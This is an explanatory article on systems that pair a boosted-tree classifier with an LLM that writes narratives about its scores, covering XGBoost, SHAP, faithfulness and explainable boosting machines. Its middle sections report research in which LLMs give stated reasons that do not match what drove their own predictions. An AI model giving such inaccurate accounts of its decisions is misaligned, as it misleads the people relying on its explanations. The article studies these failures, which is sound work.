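# Pairing a gradient-boosted classifier with a language-model explainer

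## What is a system that pairs a boosted-tree classifier with a language-model explainer?

A system of this kind splits a decision task between two models, a classifier and an explainer. The classifier makes the prediction, for example that a borrower will default or that a bank account is being used to launder money. It consists of gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees whose outputs add up to a single score. The explainer is a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It writes a few sentences, called the narrative, to tell a human reader why the classifier gave that score. The narrative does not change the prediction. A third component usually sits between the two models and calculates how much each input raised or lowered the score.

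Researchers have built such pairs for several fields. In credit, *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests three commercial LLMs as explainers for a model of loan default. In medicine, *XMorph* (Salem Ghahfarokhi, Esfahani and colleagues, 2026) uses boosted trees to classify brain tumours from features of MRI scans, and an LLM to write the rationale for the clinician. In network operations, *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks* (Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to tell engineers why a boosted-tree model expects a given error rate on an optical route. (This model outputs a number instead of a class, but the work is divided in the same way.) These three are research projects, but OCBC, a bank in Singapore, has put a version into live use. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues,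 2026) describes the bank's system, which flags suspected money mules, people whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and pass them on. The system had run in production for one month, with three analysts, when the paper was written.

### How the classifier reaches a score

The classifier works on tabular data, which is data in rows and named columns. Geng and colleagues used 39,239 loan records from the online lender LendingClub. Each row is one loan, and 24 columns hold features such as annual income, loan amount and home ownership. Another column records whether the borrower repaid. Training a classifier means finding a rule that predicts repayment from the 24 features, so that a lender can apply the rule to people whose outcome is not yet known.

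A decision tree is such a rule in the form of a flow chart. Each branching point tests one feature (is the loan amount above 20,000?) and sends the row left or right until the row reaches an end point, or leaf, that holds the answer. In boosting, that answer is a positive or negative number rather than a class label.

One small tree is easy to follow but crude. *Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001) introduced gradient boosting, which gets a better rule by adding many small trees together. It starts from the same constant for every row, measures how wrong that constant is on each training row, fits a small tree to those errors and adds the tree's output to the constant. The next tree fits the errors that remain, and so on for hundreds of rounds. For yes-or-no outcomes, the sum is in log-odds, which are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. Zero means an even chance, and the trees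 can add or subtract any amount without pushing the probability below 0 or above 1.

Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, give the arithmetic for one common implementation. For every training row the algorithm computes g, the slope of the loss function at the current prediction, and h, its curvature. With the usual loss for yes-or-no outcomes, g is p − y, where y is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, and h is p(1 − p). The best value for a leaf is then

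w = −G / (H + λ)

where G and H are the sums of g and h over the rows in that leaf, and λ is a penalty that pulls leaf values towards zero. Suppose 100 loans land in a leaf, the model so far gives each a 20% chance of default, and 40 of them in fact defaulted. G is 20 − 40 = −20 and H is 100 × 0.16 = 16. With λ set to 4, the leaf value is 20 / 20 = 1.0, so the new tree raises the log-odds of such loans by 1. In practice the algorithm first multiplies this by a small learning rate (0.03 at OCBC), so that each tree makes a slight correction and leaves room for later ones. The same sums settle where a tree branches: the algorithm tries candidate splits on the features and keeps the one that reduces the loss most.

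The other common implementations are LightGBM and CatBoost. Dou and Cao (2026), in *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences*, say all three are popular in payment-fraud detection because they perform well and process large volumes of transactions quickly.

### A loan model with two trees

A model with two trees is small enough to work through by hand. The values in this example were chosen for easy arithmetic, not learned through training. The model has two inputs, the loan amount and the applicant's income, and each is either high or low. The base log-odds of default are −1.0, a probability of about 27%. Tree 1 adds 1.2 to the log-odds if the amount is high and −0.8 if it is low. Tree 2 adds 0.8 if the amount is high and the income is low, and 0 otherwise.

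| Amount | Income | Base | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Score (log-odds) | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | −1.0 | +1.2 | +0.8 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| High | High | −1.0 | +1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Low | Low or high | −1.0 | −0.8 | 0 | −1.8 | 0.14 |

An applicant who wants a large loan on a low income therefore scores −1.0 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 1.0. This score converts to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1.0), or about 0.73.

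Income changes the score only when the amount is high. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it is a large part of why boosted trees are hard to explain, because there is no single answer to how much income counts. Anyone can follow two trees by looking at the table, but real classifiers are too large for that. The credit system in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) contains four boosted-tree models with 300 to 500 trees each, some of them eight levels deep.

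### From score to narrative

An LLM is a neural network that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and continues it one word or word fragment at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of text. Its role in the pair is to put the explanation into words. The underlying calculations produce a list of column names, each with a signed number. At OCBC, for example, one line of the list gives txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum a value of +0.34. The LLM can describe this as "a sudden spike in inflows relative to the account's longer-term baseline". Early versions of the bank's system showed analysts a chart of the numbers. Zhang and colleagues added the LLM because the analysts reported that the chart took a long time to interpret and required them to know the feature definitions.

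Most systems follow the same six steps.

1. Train the classifier on past cases with known outcomes. OCBC's model uses about 280 features per customer, such as the number of countries the customer sends money to, and takes its labels from police seizure orders and from cases that analysts had already reviewed.
2. Score a new case. The loan applicant above gets 1.0, or 73%. OCBC scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week and has the staff to investigate about 100, so the system raises an alert only above a threshold of 0.8.
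3. Compute feature attributions, a signed number for each feature that gives how far it moved this one prediction from a baseline. Nearly all of these systems use SHAP values, which take their method from game theory and add up to the score minus the baseline. For tree models an algorithm named TreeSHAP calculates them quickly.
4. Keep the few features with the largest attributions, whether positive or negative. OCBC keeps ten, Pratama and Tseng keep four.
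5. Insert those features into a prompt, together with the score and instructions.
6. Have the LLM generate the narrative, and show it to the reader beside the score. The LLM that OCBC chose takes about six seconds per alert.

Step 4 limits what any narrative can cover. A short list keeps the prompt manageable, and an analyst with a hundred alerts has no use for 280 reasons. But influence in these models can be spread across many features. At OCBC, the fifteen features that matter most on average account for only about 46% of the total size of the attributions. The top ten for a single customer may well account for more than that, since they are selected for that customer, but a narrative about them still covers only part of the score.

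The prompt is ordinary text with slots for the case data. Pratama and Tseng's template gives the LLM the role of a credit risk officer and supplies the probability of default, a risk band (high, moderate or low) and the borrower's details. It also includes the four main drivers, each with a direction and a signed number, and two short lists of features that are important to the model in general. The template ends by asking for two or three sentences that state the risk and the key factors, compare the case with typical ones and make a recommendation. OCBC's prompt adds a plain-language meaning for every feature name, along with the median and the 90th percentile across all cases, so that the LLM has some basis for calling a value unusual. Rezaei and colleagues include a rule for interpreting the signs. The rule is useful because a positive number in their system means a higher error rate,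 and a reader or an LLM could easily take "positive" to mean good.

For the loan applicant, a prompt on this pattern would include the 73% probability, the high risk band, and the two features, a high amount and a low income, each listed as raising the risk and with its number. It would also include instructions to write two sentences for a loan officer and mention no other features. A suitable narrative might be: "This application scores as high risk mainly because of the large amount requested. The applicant's low income raises the risk further."

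### Translators and autonomous explainers

In the six steps above, the explainer is a translator that receives the feature attributions and puts them into words. Some proposals leave out the attributions and give the LLM the inputs and the prediction, from which it has to infer the reasons. Geng and colleagues call an LLM in this role an autonomous explainer.

Their two prompts give the LLM different tasks. As a translator, the LLM receives a list of features in order of importance and is told to copy that order exactly, without using its own knowledge of credit to rearrange it. This is a simplified test, since the output is a list and not prose. As an autonomous explainer, the LLM is told to act as an expert credit analyst. It receives the borrower's details and the predicted probability of default, and must rank the features that most likely contributed to that prediction. One variant of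 this second prompt adds two worked examples, the training cases with the highest and lowest predicted risk, with the correct top features for each.

In the autonomous version, the prompt does not show which features drove the classifier's prediction. If two lenders' classifiers both give the same applicant a 73% chance of default, one because of the amount and the income and the other mostly because of the applicant's postcode, the explainer gets an identical prompt from both lenders and cannot distinguish the classifiers. Its explanation comes from general knowledge of what tends to make loans risky. Some of this will often match what a given classifier has learned, because the classifier learned from real loans too. Worked examples help somewhat because they carry a little information about the particular classifier, but two cases out of tens of thousands provide little evidence when the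 effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

### Faithful, plausible and useful

People call an explanation good because it is faithful, plausible or useful, but these are separate properties. A faithful explanation correctly reports what drove the classifier's output. A plausible one convinces the reader. A useful one helps the reader do something better, such as spot a wrong prediction.

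For the applicant with the 73% risk, a narrative that cites the large amount and the low income is faithful. One that cites low income and a short time in the current job is plausible, and a loan officer might prefer it, but it is unfaithful because the model has no input for employment and the narrative omits the amount. A bare printout of the attributions would be faithful but useless to most applicants.

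The gap between faithful and plausible explanations is wider with an LLM than with older tools. Pratama and Tseng point out that language models produce fluent text whether or not it is based on their input, and that this fluency makes an ungrounded rationale more persuasive. A well-written narrative is therefore very weak evidence that it gives the right reasons.

Faithfulness also requires the attributions to describe the classifier correctly and the narrative to describe the attributions correctly. In their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) warn that explanations computed after training may not follow the true rationale of a prediction. This applies to attributions even before an LLM is involved. Many evaluations test only whether the narrative matches the attributions. Rezaei and colleagues, for example, measure "correctness" as whether the text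 matches the SHAP values. A perfect result on that measure would not show whether the SHAP values describe the model accurately.

The OCBC team rated accuracy, plausibility and fitness for use separately, on a scale of 1 to 5, and a higher score on one did not always come with a higher score on another. Narratives from GPT-OSS-120B, the LLM that the bank chose, averaged 4.20 for factual accuracy, while those from Qwen3-Next-80B averaged 3.65. Both averaged 3.35 for "actionability", meaning whether an analyst could paste the text into a case report. The sample was only 20 alerts. Actionability in this sense is an evaluator's opinion of a text, so it is closer to plausibility than to usefulness as defined here. Measuring usefulness would require watching what analysts do with the narratives.

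### Other ways to combine the same models

An LLM can also influence the prediction itself, for example by supplying features to the boosted trees. It might read the free-text part of a loan application and rate how secure the applicant's job sounds from 1 to 5, which the trees then treat like any other column. Attributions can show that the rating raised the predicted risk, but not why the LLM gave that rating, leaving part of the reasoning unexplained. *Harnessing LLMs Explanations to Boost Surrogate Models in Tabular Data Classification* (Shi, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related design that uses a small language model in place of the trees. A larger LLM first explains which features it treats as important in 100 sample rows, and those explanations determine which examples the small model gets when it makes a prediction.

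Another design averages the predictions of the two models. If the trees give the loan applicant a risk of 0.73 and an LLM gives 0.51, the system reports 0.62, and the reasons behind the trees' score explain only part of that figure. People have long combined boosted trees with other kinds of neural network. Chen and Guestrin found that 17 of the 29 winning entries published from Kaggle's 2015 machine-learning contests used XGBoost. Eight of those 17 trained XGBoost alone, and most of the others combined it with neural networks.

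The classifier in a pair can also be a blend of different kinds of model. Pratama and Tseng combine four boosted-tree models with a neural network, use a second, smaller network to merge the five outputs, and have an LLM write the narrative afterwards. TreeSHAP no longer applies because the blend as a whole is not a tree model. They instead compute attributions for the entire blend with a more general method that repeatedly queries it with altered inputs. They argue that attributions from any one component would describe a model that does not make the decision.

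## Why not let one language model both decide and explain?

An LLM can read a loan application, estimate the risk of default and give its reasons in a single reply. Such a system is simpler to build than a pair of models, and the reasons at least come from the model that made the decision. The argument for a separate classifier is that it predicts better on tabular data, software can calculate which features drove its score, the explainer cannot change the decision, and developers can test or replace either model without changing the other. The accuracy claim has the most evidence behind it, but also the clearest exceptions.

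### Accuracy with many labels and with few

AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, compared LightGBM, a gradient-boosted classifier, with three small LLMs on about 396,000 LendingClub loans with 21 features each. They trained LightGBM on 80% of the loans. They gave each LLM one loan at a time, with no solved examples (zero-shot prompting), and asked for the probability that the borrower would repay. Their main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a model scores a random repaid loan above a random defaulted one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

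| Model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.73 |
| Average of LightGBM and Gemma-2-9B | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.61 |

Without any labelled loans, Gemma-2-9B got about three quarters of the way from chance to LightGBM's result. But averaging the two models' predictions did worse than using LightGBM alone. The comparison favoured LightGBM, which learned from more than 300,000 labelled loans. The researchers also removed the borrower's job title and the loan's title, which are free text that an LLM could have interpreted, and the LLMs they tested were small models from 2024.

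In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) ran a similar comparison on ten datasets in October 2026, using a much newer LLM, GPT-6 Luna. They put labelled rows into the LLM's prompt and trained LightGBM on the same rows. The scores below are macro-F1, from 0 to 100. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds, and macro-F1 averages F1 over the classes.

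| Labelled rows | GPT-6 Luna | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | – |
| 4 | 64.9 | 45.3 |
| 16 | 64.5 | 51.8 |
| 64 (nine datasets) | 66.2 | 69.1 |
| As many as fit (30 to 681) | 69.3 | 76.0 |
| Whole training set | – | 80.0 |

With 4 or 16 labelled rows, the LLM is far ahead because it can draw on general knowledge, while the trees have almost nothing to learn from. The trees catch up somewhere between 16 and 64 rows, and their lead then grows. TabPFN-3.5, a neural network built for tables, scored slightly higher than LightGBM from 64 rows on. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning mode off, so an LLM that works through each case at length might do better.

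On business data too, a trained classifier needs few labels to overtake a prompted LLM. Ding (2026), in *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model*, pooled results from 126 students who ran the same protocol on 18 datasets, covering problems such as customer churn and credit default. In 86% of comparisons, a model trained on no more than the dataset's existing labels beat the best LLM prompt. Where the crossover fell within the range of sizes tested, its median was about 6% of the training set. Ding used small GPT-4.1 models, and a trained model would probably need more labels to beat a stronger LLM.

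A lender with years of repayment records has far more labels than any of these crossover points, but a lender with a new product may have none. For the second lender, an LLM that both decides and explains is a reasonable start. Even then, the LLM can instead guide the construction of a decision tree that makes the predictions, as in *From Prompts to Trees* (2026). With two labelled examples per class, these trees averaged 75.3% accuracy over eight datasets, compared with 64.6% for CatBoost.

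### Why LLMs fall behind on wide tables

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) looked for the cause using claude-opus-4-6, a far stronger model than the three in the LendingClub test. Each prompt contained a whole training set and the rows to classify, and the LLM had to answer in a single pass without tools.

The researchers first checked whether the LLM already knew the datasets, which are public and decades old. They removed every row of one class from the examples in the prompt and asked the LLM to classify those rows. A model that learns only from the prompt cannot name the missing class, so it should score zero. The LLM labelled almost all of the rows correctly on two well-known datasets, iris and breast cancer, so it had memorised them. After this and a second check, 11 of the 19 datasets remained for the main tests of five suspected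 causes.

| Suspected cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The classes overlap | Move the classes apart in five steps | Rejected: at full separation the LLM was still only about 40% of the way from guessing to full accuracy |
| Plain text hides the columns | Add the answer itself as one of up to 60 columns | Rejected: the LLM found and copied it, with near-perfect scores at most widths |
| Long numbers confuse the model | Round to 1, 4 or 8 decimal places | Rejected: no effect |
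| Too many rows to classify at once | Send a half or a quarter of the rows per prompt | Rejected: no improvement |
| Too many columns | Blend the original columns at random into a smaller or equal number of new ones | Supported: the LLM's accuracy fell as columns were added, while eight conventional methods held steady or improved |

With about 16 or more columns, the LLM did no better on most datasets than always naming the most common class. A further test suggests that the data were not to blame. The researchers took problems with two columns and expanded them to as many as 64, each a blend of the original two. The extra columns added no information and didn't hurt the accuracy of the conventional methods, but the LLM's accuracy still dropped quickly.

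These tests probably overstate how badly an LLM would do on a real loan table of the same width, because an LLM can use the meaning of a column called "annual income", while the blended columns in the tests have no meaning. The decline on the 11 datasets was also uneven, with a correlation of only −0.21 between the number of columns and the score. The paper recommends models built for tables, which Garnelo's employer, Fundamental Technologies, develops.

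It is unclear how much meaningful feature names help LLMs. *PHBench* (2026), a benchmark on predicting startup funding, deliberately gives LLMs only anonymised numbers, and boosted trees beat them by a wide margin. The paper takes this as a sign that LLMs need informative names or text to do well. But when Ding hid the feature names from small LLMs, the effect was weak and inconsistent. Replacing each exact number with a rank from 0 to 9 hurt performance far more.

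The case for an LLM is stronger when the relevant information is in free text, such as a doctor's notes or an applicant's letter. Boosted trees can use a letter only after an LLM has turned it into a column, and a single rating from 1 to 5 loses most of what the letter contained.

All of this concerns LLMs that predict in a single pass. An LLM agent that can write and run code can train boosted trees to make the predictions. In *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026), agents write new components for boosted trees and other tabular models, and a conventional search picks the best combination for each of 45 datasets. The paper concludes that agents complement specialised tabular models and do not replace them. Such agents still leave the prediction to a separate classifier, so their success doesn't support having the LLM decide.

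### Finding out what drove an LLM's prediction

TreeSHAP does not work on an LLM, so researchers have to estimate each feature's effect by querying the model repeatedly with altered inputs. AlMarri and colleagues switched a loan's 21 features one at a time between their real values and typical ones, and recorded how the predicted probability changed. They used four random orders, each needing 22 predictions, and repeated every prediction with five sets of typical values. Explaining one loan therefore took 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 calls to the LLM, and the result is only an estimate. Their sample of 250 loans took 110,000 calls. The expense will matter less as models get cheaper.

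An LLM's prediction can depend on how the prompt sets out the data. Zhang, Ye and Zha rewrote each row in six ways that preserved its content, for example as a list, as sentences or with the columns in reverse order. The LLM Qwen3.8-27B changed 32% of its classifications under at least one of these rewrites, but only about 1% when it received the identical prompt twice. For the other models, the share that changed under at least one rewrite was 32% to 43%, although GPT-6 Luna, at the top of that range, also changed 13% of its answers when given the same prompt again. Most of the changes were in borderline cases, but in lending those are the cases where applicants are most likely to want a reason. An explanation that attributes a refusal to income is incomplete if reversing the columns would have led to an approval.

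Asking the LLM for its reasons takes much less computation than calculating SHAP values, and most users would do this, but the answers are often wrong. All three LLMs in the LendingClub test gave explanations in which a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely. But SHAP values for Gemma-2-9B's predictions showed that high ratios raised its estimated chance of repayment.

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, extended the check to four small LLMs and three financial tasks. They asked each LLM whether a feature had a positive, neutral or negative effect, and compared the answer with the direction in the LLM's SHAP values. Average agreement ranged from 25% to 57%, depending on the LLM and the prompt, compared with 33% for random answers. When predicting bankruptcy, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B each got the direction wrong for the feature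 that influenced them most. The researchers suspect that the LLMs responded to words in the feature names, such as "profit" or "liabilities", rather than to anything about their own predictions.

The wording of the question may explain some of these errors. "Positive" meant "makes bankruptcy more likely", but an LLM that answered "positive" for a healthy profit margin may have meant that profit is good. The question was also about features in general, not one case, and the SHAP values were rough estimates. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a current LLM would misdescribe a particular decision.

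Garnelo and Czarnecki tested the reasons that a stronger model, claude-opus-4-6, gave for its predictions. They gave it 20 problems with only two columns, asked for its predictions and the rule behind them, and then drew the boundary that the rule implied. The stated rule failed to match the data in 14 problems. In ten of those, the predictions were wrong too, so the model may have applied the bad rule it stated. The other four are better evidence of unfaithfulness, because the predictions were largely right and the wrong rule cannot have produced them.

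An LLM can also give sensible reasons for a prediction without using them. Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, asked Qwen 2.5 7B to predict kidney injury for 300 hospital admissions. When they added the five features that mattered most to an XGBoost model to the prompt, the LLM named many of the same features in its reasons and agreed almost perfectly with XGBoost on the direction of their effects. Its accuracy rose only from 49% to 52%, which is about chance level. When the prompt also included four solved examples, accuracy reached 75.3%, compared with 82.3% for XGBoost. Repeating attributions is evidently much easier for a small LLM than basing a decision on them, and repeating them is all the LLM has to do when it is paired with a classifier.

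### Models trained to decide and explain together

The LLMs discussed so far had no training for their task beyond a few examples in the prompt. The strongest argument against using separate models to decide and explain is that an LLM can be fine-tuned, or trained further on cases from one task. But an LLM fine-tuned only on the correct labels tends to lose the ability to explain as it gets better at predicting, because it learns to output just a label.

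Liang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TLRD*, get around this by having a large LLM write a rationale for every training row, then training a smaller LLM to produce both the rationale and the label. On Adult, a standard census dataset, this raised the F1 score of one small model, Qwen3-8B, from 57.9 to 65.7, compared with 72.0 for XGBoost. It also trailed XGBoost on the other three classification tasks. The method's explanations may not be faithful, because the large LLM has the correct answer when it writes each rationale, so the smaller one learns from justifications of known outcomes.

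*LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (Cheng, Wang and Ghose, 2026) describes LEXMA, a system that comes closer to matching gradient-boosted trees. It fine-tunes a small LLM, Qwen3-4B, to approve or deny mortgage applications, using lenders' actual decisions as the labels. The LLM writes its reasoning, then an explanation, then the decision. Training rewards the whole sequence when the decision is correct, so it discourages explanations that lead to wrong decisions.

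| Model | Accuracy on mortgage decisions |
|---|---|
| XGBoost | 87.5% |
| LEXMA | 84.5% |
| Approving every application | about 75% |
| GPT-5, without fine-tuning | 63.9% |

Some lenders might accept a loss of three percentage points for better explanations. The evidence that LEXMA's explanations are better comes from readers' preferences. Three loan professionals preferred its explanation to that of the untuned Qwen3-4B in 24 of 30 comparisons, and online participants did so in 418 of 536. No one compared LEXMA with narratives about a boosted-tree model.

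Those preferences show that the explanations are plausible. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that predicting a decision, giving a convincing reason for it and explaining it each need their own evidence. Wang is writing about LLMs as models of human choices, but the distinction applies here too. LEXMA has evidence for the first two. The third could be tested by editing the explanation before the LLM reaches its decision and checking whether the decision changes. If deleting a reason such as low income leaves a denial unchanged, that reason probably had little effect on it. Cheng and colleagues report no test of this kind, and their training does not penalise explanations that have no effect on the decision.

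### Changing the wording without changing the decision

A lender may want one explanation for its loan officers and a friendlier one for applicants. If a single LLM both decides and explains, asking for a different style of explanation can change the decision. Of the applications that lenders had approved, GPT-5 approved 64% when the prompt asked for a note to a loan officer and 71% when it asked for a note to the applicant.

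LEXMA was designed to prevent this. It trains one small set of added weights for correct decisions, freezes it, and trains a second set to make messages to applicants polite and readable. The paper's figures suggest that the second step still made the model considerably more lenient. The share of lender-approved applications that the model also approved rose from 0.889 to 0.967, while the share of its approvals that matched the lender's fell from 0.898 to 0.830. Since lenders approved about 75% of all applications, the model must have gone from approving about 75% to approving about 88%. The paper concludes that the change of tone did not materially alter the decisions, and the F1 score for these messages did stay at 0.893, but F1 missed the change because it ignores correct denials.

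In a pair, changing the explainer's prompt cannot change the score, because the classifier produces the score before the explainer starts. But if a person reads the explainer's narrative before making the final decision, as OCBC's analysts do, its wording can still affect that decision.

Separating the two tasks also makes testing easier. A bank can measure the classifier on past cases with known outcomes and separately compare the narratives with the attributions. It can switch to a better LLM without validating the predictions again, whereas updating a single LLM that does both tasks changes the decisions and the explanations together. The two parts are not fully independent, since a classifier retrained with new features needs new feature descriptions in the explainer's prompt.

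A similar division of labor is appearing among language models. Zhang, Ye and Zha mainly studied "typed decision models", language models that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. These performed about as well as ordinary LLMs and generally cost less, but they cannot explain their answers. The researchers suggest using such a model for most decisions and an LLM to explain or review the least certain ones.

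### What the explainer cannot see

The drawback of using separate models is that the explainer must rely on the prompt for information about the specific classifier, and its general knowledge may be wrong about that classifier.

In the LendingClub test, for example, a higher interest rate raised the chance of repayment predicted by LightGBM but lowered the chance predicted by all three LLMs. Most people would expect it to lower the chance, since lenders charge risky borrowers more. LightGBM's pattern may arise because the loan's credit grade already accounts for most of the risk that the interest rate reflects. An autonomous explainer would very likely tell an applicant that a high rate counted against them, even though it counted in their favour in this classifier.

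A translator can avoid that mistake, but only if the attribution is correct, the interest rate is on the short list, and the LLM reports the surprising direction instead of changing it to the expected one. Separating the classifier from the explainer doesn't guarantee any of these, but it does let anyone check the narrative against numbers calculated independently of the LLM.

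## How much accuracy do boosted trees add over models people can read directly?

Boosted trees need an explainer because nobody can follow several hundred trees. Glass-box models need much less explaining because people can read their structure directly. Examples are a small decision tree and a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If a glass-box model predicts as well as boosted trees, a lender can use it and avoid most of the work of finding out what drove each score. For yes-or-no predictions, the best glass-box models come very close to the accuracy of boosted trees on most data, but logistic regression, the one lenders know best, sometimes falls far behind.

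### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should be made with models that are interpretable by construction. She objected partly that an explanation computed after training is a simplified account of the model and is wrong wherever the two disagree. If they never disagreed, the explanation could replace the model. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) likewise describe explanations added afterwards as approximations, whereas an interpretable model's explanation represents its logic exactly. Pratama and Tseng add that some explanation methods give different answers on repeated runs, and that a dishonest developer can deliberately make them produce misleading explanations.

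*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) summarises Rudin's argument that a readable model can predict as well as an opaque one for many consequential decisions, so developers often need not choose between readability and accuracy. This contradicts the common assumption that a readable model must predict less well.

Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, object that interpretable models can sacrifice performance, a claim that benchmarks can test. Pratama and Tseng leave the debate open but take from it the practical lesson that attributions are evidence about a model, not an exact record of it. On that view, an imperfect explanation can still be worth having if someone measures how imperfect it is.

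Readability is also a matter of degree. People could directly read the weights of a logistic regression with as many features as OCBC's money-mule model, but someone would still have to pick out the important ones for each alert and put them into words.

### How an explainable boosting machine works

The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, is the main glass-box rival to boosted trees. It also uses boosting, but it limits what each tree can look at. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, describe its structure, which amounts to

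g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

For a yes-or-no outcome, the left-hand side is the log-odds. β₀ is a constant, each fᵢ is a curve that gives a number for every value of one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid that does the same for a pair of features.

The algorithm cycles through the features. For each one, it fits a shallow tree to the remaining errors using only that feature, and adds a small part of the tree's output to the model. After many rounds, the trees that use income, for example, add up to a single function of income, which a developer can plot as a curve and store as a lookup table. The algorithm then adds a few pairs of features, choosing those that would reduce the remaining errors most. It repeats the process on different subsamples of the data and averages the results.

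To score a case, the model looks up one number for each curve and grid and adds them to the constant. The explanation for that case is the same list of numbers, so it is exact. The earlier two-tree loan model has this form. Tree 1 is the curve for the loan amount, and tree 2 is a grid for amount and income together. The applicant who wants a large loan on a low income gets −1.0 from the constant, +1.2 from the amount and +0.8 from the combination, for a total of 1.0. In an ordinary boosted-tree model, a single tree can test six or eight features in a row, so the model contains no such list, and an attribution method has to divide the score among the features.

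A standard EBM cannot represent an effect that depends on three or more features at once. Suppose the extra 0.8 applied only to large loans to low-income applicants who rent their homes. The model's single-feature curves and pairwise terms could only approximate this. If all eight combinations of the three inputs were equally common, the best least-squares fit would give that group 0.7 instead of 0.8 and would be wrong by 0.1 for every other combination. The fit captures most of this three-way effect, which helps to explain why the restriction often reduces accuracy so little.

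An EBM loses all predictive power only when single features and pairs carry no information about the outcome. Krishnamoorthy built a dataset like this, in which the outcome depends on whether the number of high features in a group is odd or even. The EBM, XGBoost and LightGBM all did no better than chance. Boosted trees can represent such a pattern, but training adds one split at a time, and no first split improves the fit. EBM software can also add three-way terms, though it does not plot them in its overview of the model.

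An exact explanation of the model can still rest on imprecise estimates. Fang and colleagues point out that each curve is a single estimate that might change if the model were retrained on a new sample. The standard check is to refit the model many times, which takes a lot of computation. They propose a modified EBM that produces a confidence band around each curve with much less computation.

Reading a model directly also helps developers change it. Liyanage and Thayasivam trained an EBM to predict income on Adult, the standard census dataset, and found that sex was the fourth most important feature. They then chose new training settings that penalised differences between men and women in the rate of positive predictions. Sex dropped to tenth place, while ROC-AUC fell only from 0.929 to 0.928. Models with almost the same accuracy can rely on different features, so choosing a model that relies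 on more appropriate ones may reduce accuracy very little.

### EBMs against boosted trees

Krishnamoorthy compared six models on 40 yes-or-no prediction tasks. Twenty-four use real data from areas such as credit, marketing and health, and 16 use synthetic data designed to contain particular interactions. Krishnamoorthy split each dataset into five parts, used each part once as the test set, and chose each model's settings using a further three-way split of only the training data. The table shows four of the six models. RuleFit is a glass-box method that extracts if-then rules from a set of trees and keeps a few of them in a linear model.

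| Model | Mean rank (1 is best) | ROC-AUC, real data | ROC-AUC, synthetic data | Average number of components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 2.75 | 0.908 | 0.935 | 3,273 |
| LightGBM | 2.80 | 0.909 | 0.930 | 3,415 |
| XGBoost | 3.20 | 0.908 | 0.930 | 1,708 |
| RuleFit | 3.85 | 0.900 | 0.929 | 131 |

The gap between 2.75 and 2.80 is too small to be meaningful. The EBM also came first because of the synthetic datasets, many of which depend on pairs of features. On one with two such pairs among 100 features, the EBM scored 0.956 and XGBoost 0.881. On the real data, LightGBM was very slightly ahead. The boosted trees were tuned for only about eight seconds per search and might have done better with more. But Krishnamoorthy was proposing a different method, which the EBM beat, and so had no obvious reason to favor the EBM.

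The last column counts the pieces an auditor would have to inspect: leaves for the boosted trees, table cells for the EBM, and rules or single-feature terms for RuleFit. By this count, an EBM is no smaller than a boosted-tree model. Its advantage is that each prediction uses only one cell from each table. Using a model short enough to read in full, such as RuleFit's, lowered ROC-AUC by about 0.009 on the real data.

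The EBM does less well on TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets, 38 of them for classification. TabArena rates models on the Elo scale used in chess, with an untuned random forest (a model that averages many separately trained trees) fixed at 1,000. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of head-to-head comparisons. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard as of October 2026. The ratings below are for classification, and each is for a blend of several tuned versions of the model. The last column, which TabArena calls improvability, is the average share of a model's error that switching to the best model for each dataset would remove.

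| Model | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 1,416 | 19.3% |
| CatBoost | 1,400 | 19.0% |
| XGBoost | 1,365 | 20.1% |
| EBM | 1,302 | 22.1% |
| Linear model | 1,070 | 32.1% |

From these ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM about two times in three, but usually by a small margin. The improvability figures imply that the EBM's error is typically 3% or 4% higher than LightGBM's, and that the linear model's is nearly 20% higher. LightGBM's lead was also tiny in Krishnamoorthy's results on real data. In many uses, a difference that small would be hard to notice.

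The gap is wider for systems that predict a number, such as the optical-network model of Rezaei and colleagues. On TabArena's 13 regression datasets, LightGBM is rated 1,515 and the EBM 1,150, so LightGBM should beat the EBM nearly nine times in ten.

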